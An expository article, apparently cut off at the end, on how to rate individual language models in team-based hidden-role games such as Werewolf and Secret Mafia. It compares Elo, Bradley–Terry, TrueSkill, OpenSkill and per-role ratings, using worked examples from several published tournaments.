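# Rating Individual AI Skill in Team Games with Hidden and Unequal Roles

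## Why one player's skill is hard to read from a team's result

Werewolf is a party game in which a few players, the werewolves, know who their teammates are and hide among a larger group who do not know whom to trust. Mafia, Avalon and the video game Among Us are games of the same kind. In *Hidden-Role Games*, Carminati, Zhang and Farina (2023) define them as games in which players learn their team in private and must then recognise their teammates and cooperate with them. Researchers now have language models play these games against one another, partly because winning takes persuasion and lying as well as logic. They publish rankings that give each model its own rating, although every game is won by a team.

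The version of Werewolf most relevant here runs on Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle pit AI models against one another. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. A moderator program secretly assigns roles to eight players, making two of them werewolves, one a seer, one a doctor and four villagers. Each werewolf learns who the other is, and everyone else knows only their own role.

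At night the doctor picks one player to protect, but can't pick itself or the same player two nights in a row. The seer picks a player and learns that player's role. The werewolves vote on a victim, and if they disagree nobody dies. In the morning the moderator announces any death and reveals the dead player's role. The survivors then debate, speaking in turn for at most two rounds, and vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game and the moderator reveals their role, but a tie removes nobody. The village (seer, doctor and villagers) wins once both werewolves are out. The werewolves win as soon as there are as many of them as other players left.

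In one possible game, the werewolves kill a villager on the first night, and the seer learns that player 5 is a werewolf. In the debate, the seer accuses player 5, who calls the accuser a liar and claims to be the real seer. One villager believes the bluff. The vote goes four to three against player 5, and the moderator reveals that player 5 was a werewolf. The next night, the seer finds the second werewolf. The village then votes that player out and wins.

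Two other games recur in the literature on rating models. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) used Secret Mafia for a competition between AI agents. The game has six players and the same alternation of night and day. The mafia members know each other, and the other players may include a doctor and a detective. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) presents a text version of the game Among Us, in which five crewmates face two impostors. The crewmates win by finishing a list of tasks or by voting out the impostors, and the impostors win by matching the crewmates in number or by lasting until time runs out. In all three games, a small informed team, the minority side, plays against a larger uninformed one, the majority side.

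### What a rating is

A rating is a number attached to each player so that the difference between two numbers predicts who will win. The best-known system is Elo, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If player A has rating A and player B has rating B, the expected score of player A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a loss 0. A player rated 1600 who meets one rated 1500 has an expected score of 0.64, so it should win about 64 games in 100. After each game the rating moves by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant that sets the step size. With K = 32, the value that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso use, the stronger player gains 11.5 points for a win and drops 20.5 for a loss. An upset moves the ratings more than an expected result.

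Updating ratings game by game makes the final numbers depend on the order of the games, which is a drawback when all the results are already in. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula but fits it to every result at once, finding the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Only differences between ratings have meaning, so the zero point is arbitrary. In chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues fit Bradley–Terry ratings and set the weakest model's rating to 0.

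Analysts use the bootstrap to show how far a rating could have moved by chance. They draw games at random from their records, allowing repeats, until they have as many as in the original set, then recompute the ratings. They repeat this about a thousand times. The bootstrap interval is the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the recomputed values.

Elo and Bradley–Terry model a contest between two players. The later TrueSkill system can rate players in teams because it adds up teammates' performances, but hidden-role games pose the same difficulties for it as for any other method.

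### What the team's result hides

Six players won the game above. Among them, the seer found both werewolves, one villager died on the first night without speaking, and another villager voted against the seer and nearly made the team lose. All three get the same win. Player 5, whose bluff fell one vote short of removing the seer, gets the same loss as its silent partner.

Survival is not a reliable measure of a player's skill either. *Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008), a mathematical study of the game, defines the objectives so that players do not care whether they live or die as long as their group wins. Game Arena's instructions to the models also put team victory ahead of survival, so a villager who dies while exposing a werewolf may have played well.

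Analysts can still get pairwise results from a team game by counting every winner as having beaten every loser, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues do for one set of their Werewolf ratings. A village win with eight different models then yields twelve pairwise victories, six winners times two losers, but all twelve come from a single event. The researchers correctly resample whole games in their bootstrap, since resampling the twelve comparisons separately would make the ratings look far more certain than they are. Two models on the same side yield no comparison, so no number of games would separate their contributions unless the teams were constantly reshuffled.

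The sides are also unequal in size and power, and Braverman and colleagues showed that the balance between them depends heavily on information. When no player can investigate, the citizens can do no better than vote out a player chosen by a fair lottery each day, because the mafia can always pass for citizens by going along with it. Under that strategy, a mafia whose size is of the order of the square root of the population has a fair chance, so about 100 members could compete with a town of 10,000. With a single detective, the contest is even only if the mafia makes up a fixed fraction of the town. These results are for very large populations, so for eight players they support only the direction of the effect, which is that a detective helps the citizens.

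Game Arena's version of Werewolf has two werewolves and six other players. If the seer and the doctor do nothing, one villager dies every night, and the village votes out a player at random each day, seven players remain at the first vote. That vote removes a werewolf with probability 2/7, after which the village wins with probability 7/15. If it removes a villager instead, the village wins with probability 2/15. Overall, the village wins 8 games in 35, or about 23 per cent.

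*Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) simulated 100,000 games with the same eight roles and found that a village whose members shared no information won 1.2 per cent of the time. When the seer announced every werewolf it found and the villagers always believed it, the village won every time. The players in all these calculations are equally skilled, but their win rates would make one side look far better than the other. Game Arena's designers changed several rules to make the sides more even, though the village kept a modest advantage in their tests. As long as either side has an advantage, a model's raw win rate depends partly on the roles it happened to get.

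In hidden-role games, unlike football, most players do not know who their teammates are. In Werewolf, villagers often work against their own teammates by mistake. A persuasive villager who wrongly concludes that the seer is a werewolf does more damage than a less persuasive one would, so the same skill can help or hurt the team.

Credit is also hard to assign in principle. Bailis and colleagues studied cases where a seer publicly named a werewolf. The village exiled the seer instead in 23 per cent of these cases when GPT-3.5 was the seer, and never when GPT-4o was. They attributed the difference to persuasive skill. But in their tournament a single model filled the whole village side, so the villagers who refused to believe GPT-3.5 were GPT-3.5 as well. We therefore can't tell from this design whether the speaker or the listeners were at fault. Each model also played the seer in no more than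 about twenty games, a very small sample.

### The quantity a rating should estimate

Research on robots and software agents that must cooperate with strangers offers a workable way to decide which of two models is better at such a game. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) proposes a procedure for comparing two agents. An evaluator draws a task at random, draws a team from a stated pool of possible teammates, and removes one member at random. Each agent then fills the same gap in turn, and the evaluator records the team's score. After many repetitions, the agent with the higher total is the better teammate for those tasks and that pool.

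The idea carries over to hidden-role games with one adjustment. In the robot-soccer example of Stone and colleagues the opposing team is part of the task, whereas in Werewolf the opponents come from the same collection of models as the teammates. Call one player's place in one game a seat, and call the models that fill the other seats, with the frequency of each, the opponent pool, teammates included. The substitution effect of model X over model Y is then

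effect = average over line-ups of [P(team wins with X in the seat) − P(team wins with Y in the seat)]

where the seat carries a fixed role and the line-ups for the other seven seats come from the pool. This is the quantity that a rating of individual skill ought to estimate. It is measured in chances of winning, and it treats the model as what it is in the game, one part of a team.

Nobody can work out one player's skill from a team's result without specifying a role, a replacement and a pool. The table shows why, using invented numbers for three models. Each entry is the percentage of games the team wins with that model in the seat.

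| Seat and pool | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, trusting pool | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| Seer, trusting pool | 57 | 60 | 52 |
| Werewolf, suspicious pool | 36 | 40 | 38 |

Player A might be worth ten points more than player B as a werewolf among trusting players, but three points less as a seer among the same players. Among suspicious players, A might be worth four points less than B even as a werewolf. A's value also depends on the player it is compared with. As a werewolf among trusting players, A might be worth five points less than a third player, C. All these figures could be correct at once, so whether A is better than B depends on the role and the other players.

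Averaging over the roles gives a single number, but someone still has to choose how much weight each role gets. With random dealing in Game Arena's version, a player is a plain villager in half its games, a werewolf in a quarter, and the seer or the doctor in an eighth each. A researcher who cares mainly about deception would want to give the werewolf games more weight, and might get a different ranking from the same records.

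In real games of Werewolf, Bailis and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 werewolves tended to sow doubt through long, indirect remarks that seemed cooperative, and that villagers played by Gemini 1.5 Pro found these remarks suspicious. This hints that a werewolf's value depends on who is listening, but the observation rests on only ten games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, who have much more data, compute a "Substitution Index", the average change in a team's win rate when one model replaces another, separately for villagers, werewolves, seers and doctors. Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved the team in every role, whichever model it replaced. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect varied with the role and the model it replaced. So a clearly strongest player may rank first whatever the role or the model replaced, at least within one pool of models, while the order in the middle of the table depends on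 both.

Most hidden-role games have no standard of perfect play against which to measure a model. Chess comes close to having one, and the Game Arena team also matches its chess models against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any of them, to place them on an outside scale. Among hidden-role games, Avalon with five and six players is an exception, because Carminati and colleagues computed exact equilibria for it, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy. For Mafia, however, Brand (2026), in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, still calls the ideal strategies a major open question, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues consider an exact equilibrium for Werewolf in free conversation computationally infeasible. Without such a standard, models can only be measured against other players, so it matters a great deal who those players are.

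### The running example

The Game Arena Werewolf tournament provides the most evidence on these questions of the studies discussed so far, and it is the only one where all the rating methods can be applied side by side. Eight models played 31,472 games under the rules above, and the organisers have released the full records. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the results on 2 February 2026, with a leaderboard dated 22 January. Newer models have since superseded these eight, so the tournament is useful as a worked example but does not show which AI plays Werewolf best today.

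The organisers' official ranking rests on a game-theoretic method of their own, but they also computed Elo ratings from the pairwise results, with the weakest model at 0:

| Model | Elo rating | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 151 | 144 to 160 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 124 | 116 to 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 122 | 115 to 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 | 103 to 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 89 to 105 |
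| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 50 | 43 to 59 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 33 to 48 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | fixed |

The intervals are narrow because there are so many games, but they account only for sampling error and would be just as narrow if the pool were unusual.

The Werewolf ratings are close together. Gemini 3 Pro Preview is rated 151 points above GPT-5 mini, which by the Elo formula means its team should win about 70 per cent of the time when the two are on opposite sides. In Game Arena's chess tournament the gap between them is 800 points, for an expected score of 99 per cent. GPT-5 mini may really be closer to the top at Werewolf than at chess, but some of the difference must come from the game itself, because a model makes every move for its side in chess and holds only one of eight seats in Werewolf.

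## TrueSkill: from a team's result to individual ratings

Elo and Bradley–Terry can rate Werewolf players only from duels, whereas TrueSkill works directly from the team's result. Microsoft built it for its online gaming service, Xbox Live, where arranging even matches among strangers in changing teams required a rating for each player. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel (2006) set out the model in *TrueSkill* and tested it on the video game Halo 2.

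Researchers widely use TrueSkill to rank language models. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) uses it to rate models that set each other questions, where every comparison is one against one. Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use it in *TextArena*, a large collection of text games with a live leaderboard, partly because they consider it accurate for both team and individual games. The MindGames competition, which runs on TextArena, also uses TrueSkill to rate its Secret Mafia agents.

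How well TrueSkill suits hidden-role games depends mostly on one assumption, that a team is as strong as the sum of its members.

### The model

TrueSkill describes each player's skill by a normal distribution whose mean μ is the best current estimate and whose standard deviation σ measures the uncertainty in that estimate. A newcomer starts at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.3. The Xbox Live leaderboard showed μ − 3σ, which starts at 0, so nobody could reach the top through a few lucky games.

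A player's performance varies from game to game, so TrueSkill models it as a random draw from a normal distribution centred on their skill, with standard deviation β = 25/6, or about 4.2. A player whose skill is β higher than an opponent's wins a duel about 76 per cent of the time. A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and the team with the higher sum wins. The full model also has a margin for draws, which is unnecessary for Werewolf and Mafia.

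Before a game, the probability that team A beats team B is therefore

P(A wins) = Φ( (sum of μ in A − sum of μ in B) / c )

c² = sum of (σ² + β²) over all players in both teams

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The quantity c collects all the uncertainty in the game, both about the players' skills and about how they will perform on the day.

After the game, Bayes' rule combines the old estimates with the result. The exact answer is no longer a normal distribution, so Herbrich and colleagues replace it with the normal distribution that matches its mean and variance, and use that as the starting point for the next game. For two teams and no draws, their equations reduce to

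t = (sum of winners' μ − sum of losers' μ) / c

winner: μ rises by (σ²/c) × V(t)

loser: μ falls by (σ²/c) × V(t)

everyone: σ² shrinks by the fraction (σ²/c²) × W(t)

with V(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t) and W(t) = V(t) × (V(t) + t), where φ is the height of the normal curve. V is large when the winners were the underdogs and close to zero when they were heavy favourites.

In a duel between two newcomers, t = 0 and V = 0.80. The winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and each player's variance σ² falls by about a quarter. The documentation of the Python package *TrueSkill* (Lee, 2018) gives 29.4 for the winner of the same duel because the package's default draw probability is 10%.

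### Teammates move together

The change in μ depends on a player's own σ and on two quantities, c and t, that are the same for everyone in the game. Two teammates with equal uncertainty therefore move by exactly the same amount. In the Werewolf game described earlier, the seer who found both werewolves and the villager who voted against the seer would gain the same number of points. Nothing about speeches, votes or night actions enters the formula. (Microsoft's later TrueSkill 2 does use some individual statistics.)

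Teammates' ratings change by different amounts only when their uncertainties differ. The rating of a newcomer with σ = 8.3 changes about nine times as much as that of a veteran with σ = 2.8, regardless of which of them decided the game.

Team games also give less information about each player than duels do. When eight newcomers play four against four, each player's rating moves by 2.1 points and its variance falls by about 6 per cent, a quarter of the fall after a duel. According to Lee's documentation, TrueSkill needs roughly 12 matches to estimate a player's skill in duels, 46 in four against four and 91 in eight against eight. Those figures assume that the model describes the game correctly.

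### When results can separate teammates

Even a long record of games can distinguish teammates' skills only if the line-ups change. Each game gives evidence only about the sum of the villagers' skills minus the sum of the werewolves' skills. If models A and B always play on the same side, the results give evidence only about the sum of their skills, A + B.

TrueSkill doesn't flag this situation. If A and B start with the usual uncertainty, exact Bayesian arithmetic would never bring either player's σ below 5.9, because the difference between their skills never becomes less uncertain. TrueSkill stores a separate σ for each player and ignores the correlation between them, so both values keep shrinking below 5.9. A leaderboard could then show narrow intervals for two models that no game has compared.

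Now suppose the line-ups vary. Eight models fill the eight seats, and the werewolves are A and C in some games and B and C in others. Only A and B switch sides between the two sets of games, so the village's lead in total skill changes by twice the difference between A's skill and B's. If the village wins more often when A is a werewolf, TrueSkill gives B the higher rating. Eight models can form 28 werewolf pairs, and random dealing soon produces them all.

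An analyst can test for this before fitting anything by making a table with one row per game and one column per model. Each entry is +1 for a villager, −1 for a werewolf and 0 for a model that sat out. The results can separate every model only if no weighted combination of the columns is zero in every row. A table with two identical columns, like those of A and B above, fails the test.

Passing it isn't enough, because the reasoning also assumes that A's skill is the same on both sides and that a team's skill is the sum of its members' skills. Herbrich and colleagues had some evidence against the second assumption. They replayed thousands of Halo 2 games and counted how often each system ranked the teams in the wrong order before the game. TrueSkill beat Elo by about one percentage point in duels, free-for-all games and eight against eight. In four against four, it was slightly worse, with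 35.2 per cent errors to Elo's 34.9, and it was also worse at identifying evenly matched games. They suggested that adding skills might be wrong for that mode, since most of those games were Capture the Flag.

The assumption is probably further from the truth in Werewolf, where a villager's persuasiveness can hurt the village as well as help it.

### Six against two

Teams of unequal size create a separate problem from the first game. If eight newcomers play Game Arena's version of Werewolf, the six villagers' ratings total 6 × 25 = 150 and the two werewolves' ratings total 2 × 25 = 50. With c = 26.4, the predicted chance of a village win is 99.99 per cent.

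| All players new | Predicted win for the larger side | Points each player moves if the larger side wins | Points each player moves if the smaller side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 4 | 50% (equal sides) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 against 2 (Secret Mafia) | 98.6% | 0.11 | 7.7 |
| 6 against 2 (Werewolf) | 99.99% | 0.0008 | 10.6 |

A werewolf win raises both werewolves' ratings to 35.6 and lowers all six villagers' ratings to 14.4. A village win barely changes the ratings, because the formula treats it as almost certain. But when Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats in 500 games, the village won only 56.7 per cent of them.

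The total number of points also changes. When teams have equal sizes and uncertainties, the winners gain as many points as the losers lose. Here a werewolf win adds 10.6 points to each of two players and takes 10.6 from each of six, so the total falls by 42 and the average drops from 25 to 19.7. Village wins restore almost none of these points. The average keeps falling until the predicted village win rate roughly matches the real one.

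We can calculate where it stops by assuming that all eight players have the same known skill s. The village then leads by 6s − 2s = 4s, and c is √8 × β, or 11.8. A 56.7 per cent win rate requires 4s/11.8 = 0.169, so s = 0.5. Even with the full starting uncertainty, s is only 1.1, far below 25.

With equal teams, adding the same number to everyone's rating leaves every prediction unchanged, just as in Elo. With six against two, it adds four times that number to the village's lead, so the general level of the ratings depends on how balanced the game is. Under Game Arena's standard rules, for example, the village won 73.4 per cent of the self-play games, which corresponds to a common skill of 1.8. Under the balanced rules, the same model in the same seats comes out at 0.5, although it had not become a worse player. If the minority side won more than half the games, the common skill would have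 to be negative.

These effects need not distort the models' ranking in the long run, because a ranking depends on differences between ratings, and predictions are reasonable once the average rating has settled near its natural level. The harm is mostly in the early games. Whoever happens to be a werewolf in the first few werewolf wins gains a large bonus, and everyone on the village side loses rating. That bonus can fade over thousands of games, but many tournaments give each agent only about fifty.

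### OpenSkill and the Game Arena records

According to Lee, Microsoft permits TrueSkill only in Xbox Live games and non-commercial projects, which is one reason to look for an alternative. OpenSkill is an open-source package built on formulas that Ruby Weng and Chih-Jen Lin published in 2011. Like TrueSkill, it keeps a mean and uncertainty for each player and adds up the players' skills to get the team's. The main difference is that OpenSkill's formulas calculate ratings directly, while TrueSkill uses an approximation that has to repeat its calculations when a game has more than two teams.

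With two teams, a team's predicted chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−d/c)), where d is its summed μ minus the other team's and c² is the sum of all the players' σ² plus 2β². Each winner's μ rises by (σ²/c)(1 − p), where σ is that player's own and p is the winning team's predicted chance. Each loser's μ falls by the same formula.

With the same eight newcomers, the village's predicted chance of winning is now 98.4 per cent. A werewolf win moves each player's rating by 2.8 points and a village win by 0.05. The jump after a werewolf win is smaller than TrueSkill's because one minus a probability can never exceed 1, whereas V keeps growing as the upset becomes less likely. The pool still loses points, but more slowly, and the rating level that fits a 56.7 per cent village win rate is again close to zero, at about 0.4.

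Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran OpenSkill on all the games of their Werewolf tournament. It ranked the models much as their pairwise Elo ratings and their own game-theoretic method did, but its intervals for the top models overlapped more than the game-theoretic method's. The researchers object that traditional ratings mix a model's skill with the win rates of the roles it was assigned. With so many games and random role assignment, every model plays werewolf in nearly the same share of its games, and the starting rating no longer matters. The similar rankings are therefore expected, and they don't show that OpenSkill would be reliable in a small tournament.

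### The MindGames ratings

Secret Mafia at MindGames was such a tournament. Revac_8, an agent that Arya, Anish and Ranjan (2026) describe in *Revac*, came first in the Unlimited division, which allowed models of any size. It won 82.7 per cent of its 52 games, but its rating fell from 25 to 13.9. The next two agents finished at 7.8 and 4.7. The ten agents that *MINDGAMES* lists in this division all won at least half their games, but their ratings average 2.9.

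If games were rated as one-on-one matches, a newcomer with Revac_8's record would normally end above 25, unless its opponents had very low ratings. Unequal teams could explain the low ratings. If the server rated each game as four players against two, a mafia win between newcomers would lower the players' combined rating by 15 points, and a town win would raise it by only 0.2. The mafia role also had a clear advantage in the competition, so ratings would tend to settle below zero.

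The baseline agents' ratings could also explain this. The organisers reset the competitors' ratings before the final stage, but in the Unlimited division they kept baseline agents in the queue with fixed ratings from the earlier stage. If those ratings were low, beating a baseline would have raised a competitor's rating only slightly and losing to one would have lowered it a lot, however the server grouped the players. The published accounts of the rating system, in *MINDGAMES* and by Guertler and colleagues, give the starting values and the reasons for choosing TrueSkill, but not how the system divided six players into teams.

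The Efficient division, for small open-weight models, provides a partial check. The organisers ran its agents in a single shared pool over three days. The seven agents in the final table have ratings from 5.2 to 27.2, with an average of about 14. Under a scheme that roughly conserves points, the average should have stayed near 25, unless agents missing from the table held the surplus. The drop therefore suggests unequal teams.

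But 14 is too high for that explanation as well. Six agents rated 14, with uncertainties of about 3, would give the town a 99 per cent chance of winning, yet the mafia had the advantage in this game. Ratings that inaccurate should have kept falling over the 79 to 132 games each agent played. Either the server grouped the players in some other way, or something else affected the numbers. Unequal team size may still have caused the low ratings, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

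Freezing some of the ratings would make this worse under a four-against-two grouping. The MindGames organisers also released an offline test in which a new agent plays 96 games of Secret Mafia against four reference agents whose ratings stay fixed at 27.2, 23.8, 18.4 and 12.5. Suppose the new agent's side wins half the time in either role. For TrueSkill to predict this, the agent would need a rating of about −20 as a townsperson, because the town's total rating is already too high, and about +61 as a mafia member. Its final rating would then depend heavily on how many of the 96 games it played as mafia.

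### Remedies

The simplest option is not to compute a rating for such games. *LLMARENA* (2024), an earlier benchmark, used TrueSkill for most of its two-player games but not for Undercover, a hidden-role game of four against one. Each model played 100 games of Undercover as the undercover player against four copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and its score was its win rate. This score is close to the substitution effect defined earlier, but only for one role and one fixed set of opponents.

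Analysts who want to keep TrueSkill can average the members' performances instead of adding them. In a game of eight newcomers, each side then averages 25 and has a 50 per cent chance of winning. After a werewolf win, each werewolf gains 3.6 points and each villager loses 1.2, so the pool's total stays the same. But averaging assumes that one werewolf has as much influence on the result as three villagers. It also can't represent game balance, because it always gives equally skilled sides a 50 per cent chance. At Game Arena, a model that was dealt the village more often than others would therefore still gain some points it hadn't earned.

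Lee's package generalises this by letting the user give each player a weight. The setting is intended for someone who joined a match halfway through and should count as half a player. A weight of one third for every villager reproduces the averaging exactly. Other weights could make the seer count for more than a plain villager, if data supported a particular figure.

Weights handle game balance poorly, though. With the villagers' weight set to 0.35, TrueSkill correctly gives the village a 56.7 per cent chance of winning when all eight players are newcomers. Once their skill estimates are precise, the same weight and the same average skill of 25 give the village a 65 per cent chance, because c has shrunk and the village's small lead has a larger effect.

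A fixed offset per side handles balance more directly. The model starts all ratings at 0 instead of 25, still sums them by team, and adds a constant h to the village's total. For players of equal and known skill, a 56.7 per cent village win rate requires h = 2.0. The first game between newcomers moves every rating by about two points whichever side wins, instead of by 10.6 points or not at all depending on the winner. The analyst also has to hold the average rating at zero, because raising every rating by one point has the same effect on the predictions as raising h by four.

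The offset h is calculated from the self-play win rate of 56.7 per cent, which has a margin of 4.3 points either way, so h could be anywhere between 0.7 and 3.3. That win rate also comes from one model playing itself, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues note that such win rates change with the model. Estimating h from the tournament's own games, together with the ratings, avoids relying on a win rate from a different pool.

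Averaging, weights and offsets all correct for the size and strength of the sides, but they still give equally uncertain teammates in the same role the same rating update. They also assign each model a single skill, so a model that is a strong werewolf and a weak villager gets a rating somewhere between the two. Measuring the two skills separately requires a rating for each side, whatever the value of h.

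## Separate Elo ratings for each role

In chess, White moves first and wins more often than Black, so a player who drew White unusually often would look better than they are. Statisticians can correct for this by giving each player a single rating and adding a fixed bonus for whoever has White, or by rating each player twice, once with each colour.

Both remedies also apply to hidden-role games, where they answer Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' objection to traditional ratings. The only addition is to average the members' ratings into one team rating. Averaging is one of the remedies for TrueSkill's trouble with unequal teams.

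### One skill and a fixed offset

With an offset, each model has a single rating, which it keeps whichever side it plays. The chance of a village win is

P(village wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((W − V − h)/400))

where V is the average rating of the players on the village side, W is the average rating of the werewolves, and h is the offset in rating points. A positive h favours the village.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, trace this model to Davidson and Beaver (1977). It suits taste tests as well as sport, because people may prefer a sample just because they tried it first. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (2026) gives the version for updating ratings after each game. The offset changes the expected score E, and the winners then gain K × (S − E) as usual. The offset can represent any identifiable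 factor that favours one side, and it equals the number of rating points the other side would need to make the game even.

The village's 56.7 per cent win rate in Game Arena's self-play games corresponds to h = 400 × log10(0.567/0.433), or about 47 points. With K = 32, when the teams have equal average ratings, each villager gains 13.9 points for a win and loses 18.1 for a defeat. These gains and losses cancel over many games, so a model does not benefit from being assigned to the village often.

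With eight competitors, the model has only eight free parameters: seven rating differences and one offset for the village's advantage. Every game helps to estimate the offset, but the model assumes that the advantage is the same for all competitors, strong or weak.

Even in chess, White's advantage may not be the same at every skill level. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, examined 11,802 decisive tournament games and found slight, inconclusive evidence that the advantage grows with the players' strength. He proposes an offset that changes with the two players' average strength, which adds one parameter.

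### A rating for each side

The alternative is to treat a model as two competitors. Model A has one rating as a villager and another as a werewolf, and the formula no longer needs an offset:

P(village wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((W − V)/400))

Here V is the average villager rating of the villagers, and W is the average werewolf rating of the werewolves. Butler and Whelan describe the same step in sport, where "team A at home" and "team A away" become separate entries in the table. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's Deception Elo is also a role-specific rating, for play as an impostor in Among Us.

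The offset model is a special case of this one, in which every AI's villager rating exceeds its werewolf rating by the same h. Separate ratings allow an AI to be a strong werewolf and a weak villager. Both rating models still assume that only the difference between the two sides' ratings matters, so neither can represent a werewolf whose manner fools one AI and alerts another.

Rating eight models now takes 15 free parameters instead of eight, and each rating draws on only some of a model's games. An analyst could split the ratings further into werewolf, villager, seer and doctor, but that takes 31 parameters, and the ratings for the rarer roles would rest on very few games.

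After N evenly matched games against opponents of known strength, a fitted rating has a standard error (its typical chance error) of about 347/√N points. After 30 games, the standard error is about 63 points, and a 95 per cent interval extends roughly 125 points in each direction. These figures assume that the model fills every seat on its team, and a model that fills only one of several seats needs many more games for the same precision.

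Small samples also make it more likely that an AI wins every game it plays in a role. Butler and Whelan show that the best-fitting ratings don't exist if the competitors can be split into two groups and one group won every game against the other. An AI that won all its games as a werewolf would have an infinite werewolf rating, even if it often lost as a villager. The offset model has this problem less often because it combines the AI's results from both roles.

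Butler and Whelan also note that a single home advantage often fits a league's data, but perhaps only because there is too little data to show otherwise. Similarly, a tournament with a few dozen games per model may not justify separate ratings, even if a model's skills in the two roles differ.

### Foaster's Werewolf benchmark

Foaster.ai, a French company, used separate ratings for a six-player version of Werewolf. Two werewolves face four villagers, who include a seer and a witch. The witch can save one of the werewolves' victims and poison one player per game. Before the first night, the players elect a mayor, who breaks ties in the daytime vote. One model plays both werewolves and another plays all four villagers.

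The Decoder, a technology news site, reported 210 games in total and ten games per role for every pair of models. These figures contradict each other, because seven models make 21 pairs, and ten games in each role would come to 420 games. Foaster reports ten matches per pair and 60 per model, which agrees with the total of 210. Its series are balanced by role, so each model in a pair plays the werewolves five times and the village five times. Each model's rating for each side therefore rests on 30 games.

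| Model | Werewolf rating | Villager rating | Overall score | Villager minus werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1508 | 1476 | 1492 | −32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1163 | 1360 | 1261 | +197 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1103 | 1273 | 1188 | +170 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1077 | 1274 | 1176 | +197 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1107 | 1239 | 1173 | +132 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1168 | 1091 | 1130 | −77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 931 | 1030 | 980 | +99 |

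The overall score is the plain average of the two ratings. GPT-5 has the highest rating in both roles. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes second overall, mainly because of its play as a villager. As a werewolf, it is level with Kimi-K2, which ranks second in that role and sixth as a villager.

The plain average weights both roles equally, although a model assigned roles at random in this game would be a werewolf only a third of the time. The choice of weights affects the middle of the rankings. For example, if the werewolf rating made up three quarters of the score, Kimi-K2 would rise from sixth place to third.

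The ratings also have not settled. GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 games, or about 97 per cent, but the players' ratings predict a win rate of about 86 per cent. Each game can change an Elo rating by only a limited amount, and 60 games were too few for GPT-5's ratings to reach their proper level. Fitting the ratings fully to the results might have made them too high instead. If both of GPT-5's defeats had come on the same side, its rating on the other side would have been infinite.

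### SocialGym

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) applied side ratings more widely, testing ten models on 22 games of social skill, from the prisoner's dilemma to Werewolf. Three of the models are OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the other seven are open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

In the six games with hidden roles, one model fills every seat of a team. No model plays against itself in the tournament. Each pair of models plays each game six times, three times with each model on the minority side, so a model plays 54 games of Werewolf, 27 on each side. The researchers fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results and set the average rating to 1000. They add a mild penalty for extreme ratings, which keeps the ratings finite when a model wins or loses every game.

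The clearest example comes from Resistance, in which five players vote on teams for up to five missions and two hidden spies try to sabotage them. GPT-5-mini has the highest Resistance-side rating of the ten models, 1296, but its spy rating of 1076 is in the middle of the ranking. When it led a Resistance team, it proposed a team containing a spy 43 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for a random choice. Qwen2.5-3B has the opposite pattern, with a spy rating of 1050 and the lowest Resistance-side rating, 603.

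Each of the ten models has two ratings in each of the six games, which gives 60 gaps between ratings. He and colleagues found that 37 of these gaps exceed 100 points and that the median is 190. By the formula above, the difference between two ratings based on 27 games each has a standard error of about 95 points, so a single gap of 190 is barely distinguishable from chance. Patterns across models are more reliable, and all ten models did better as the minority in Chameleon and worse as the minority in Spyfall.

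The published intervals overstate the precision of the ratings. He and colleagues also split each team result into pairwise results, eight for a game of Werewolf with four villagers and two werewolves. But their bootstrap resamples these pairwise results, while Game Arena's resamples whole games. For a rating based on Werewolf alone, this makes the interval too narrow by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight.

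SocialGym also tests the offset model, because He and colleagues had each model play against itself, mostly for 60 games. If the village had the same advantage for every model, the werewolves should win equally often whichever model is playing. They won 37 per cent of games with GPT-5-mini, 40 per cent with GPT-4o and 90 per cent with Gemma3-12B. In Resistance, the spies won from 15 per cent of games with Qwen3-1.7B to 100 per cent with Qwen2.5-3B. Sampling error in 60 games is about 13 percentage points either way, so a single offset cannot explain differences this large.

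Side ratings do better here, because the gap between a model's two ratings predicts its results against itself. In Resistance, GPT-5-mini is rated 220 points lower as a spy than as a Resistance member, which implies that its spies should win 22 per cent of games against its own Resistance team. They won 33 per cent. Qwen2.5-3B is rated 447 points higher as a spy, which implies 93 per cent, close to the 100 per cent observed. These are only two cases, but the ratings were calculated without the games each model played against itself.

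### Teams of copies

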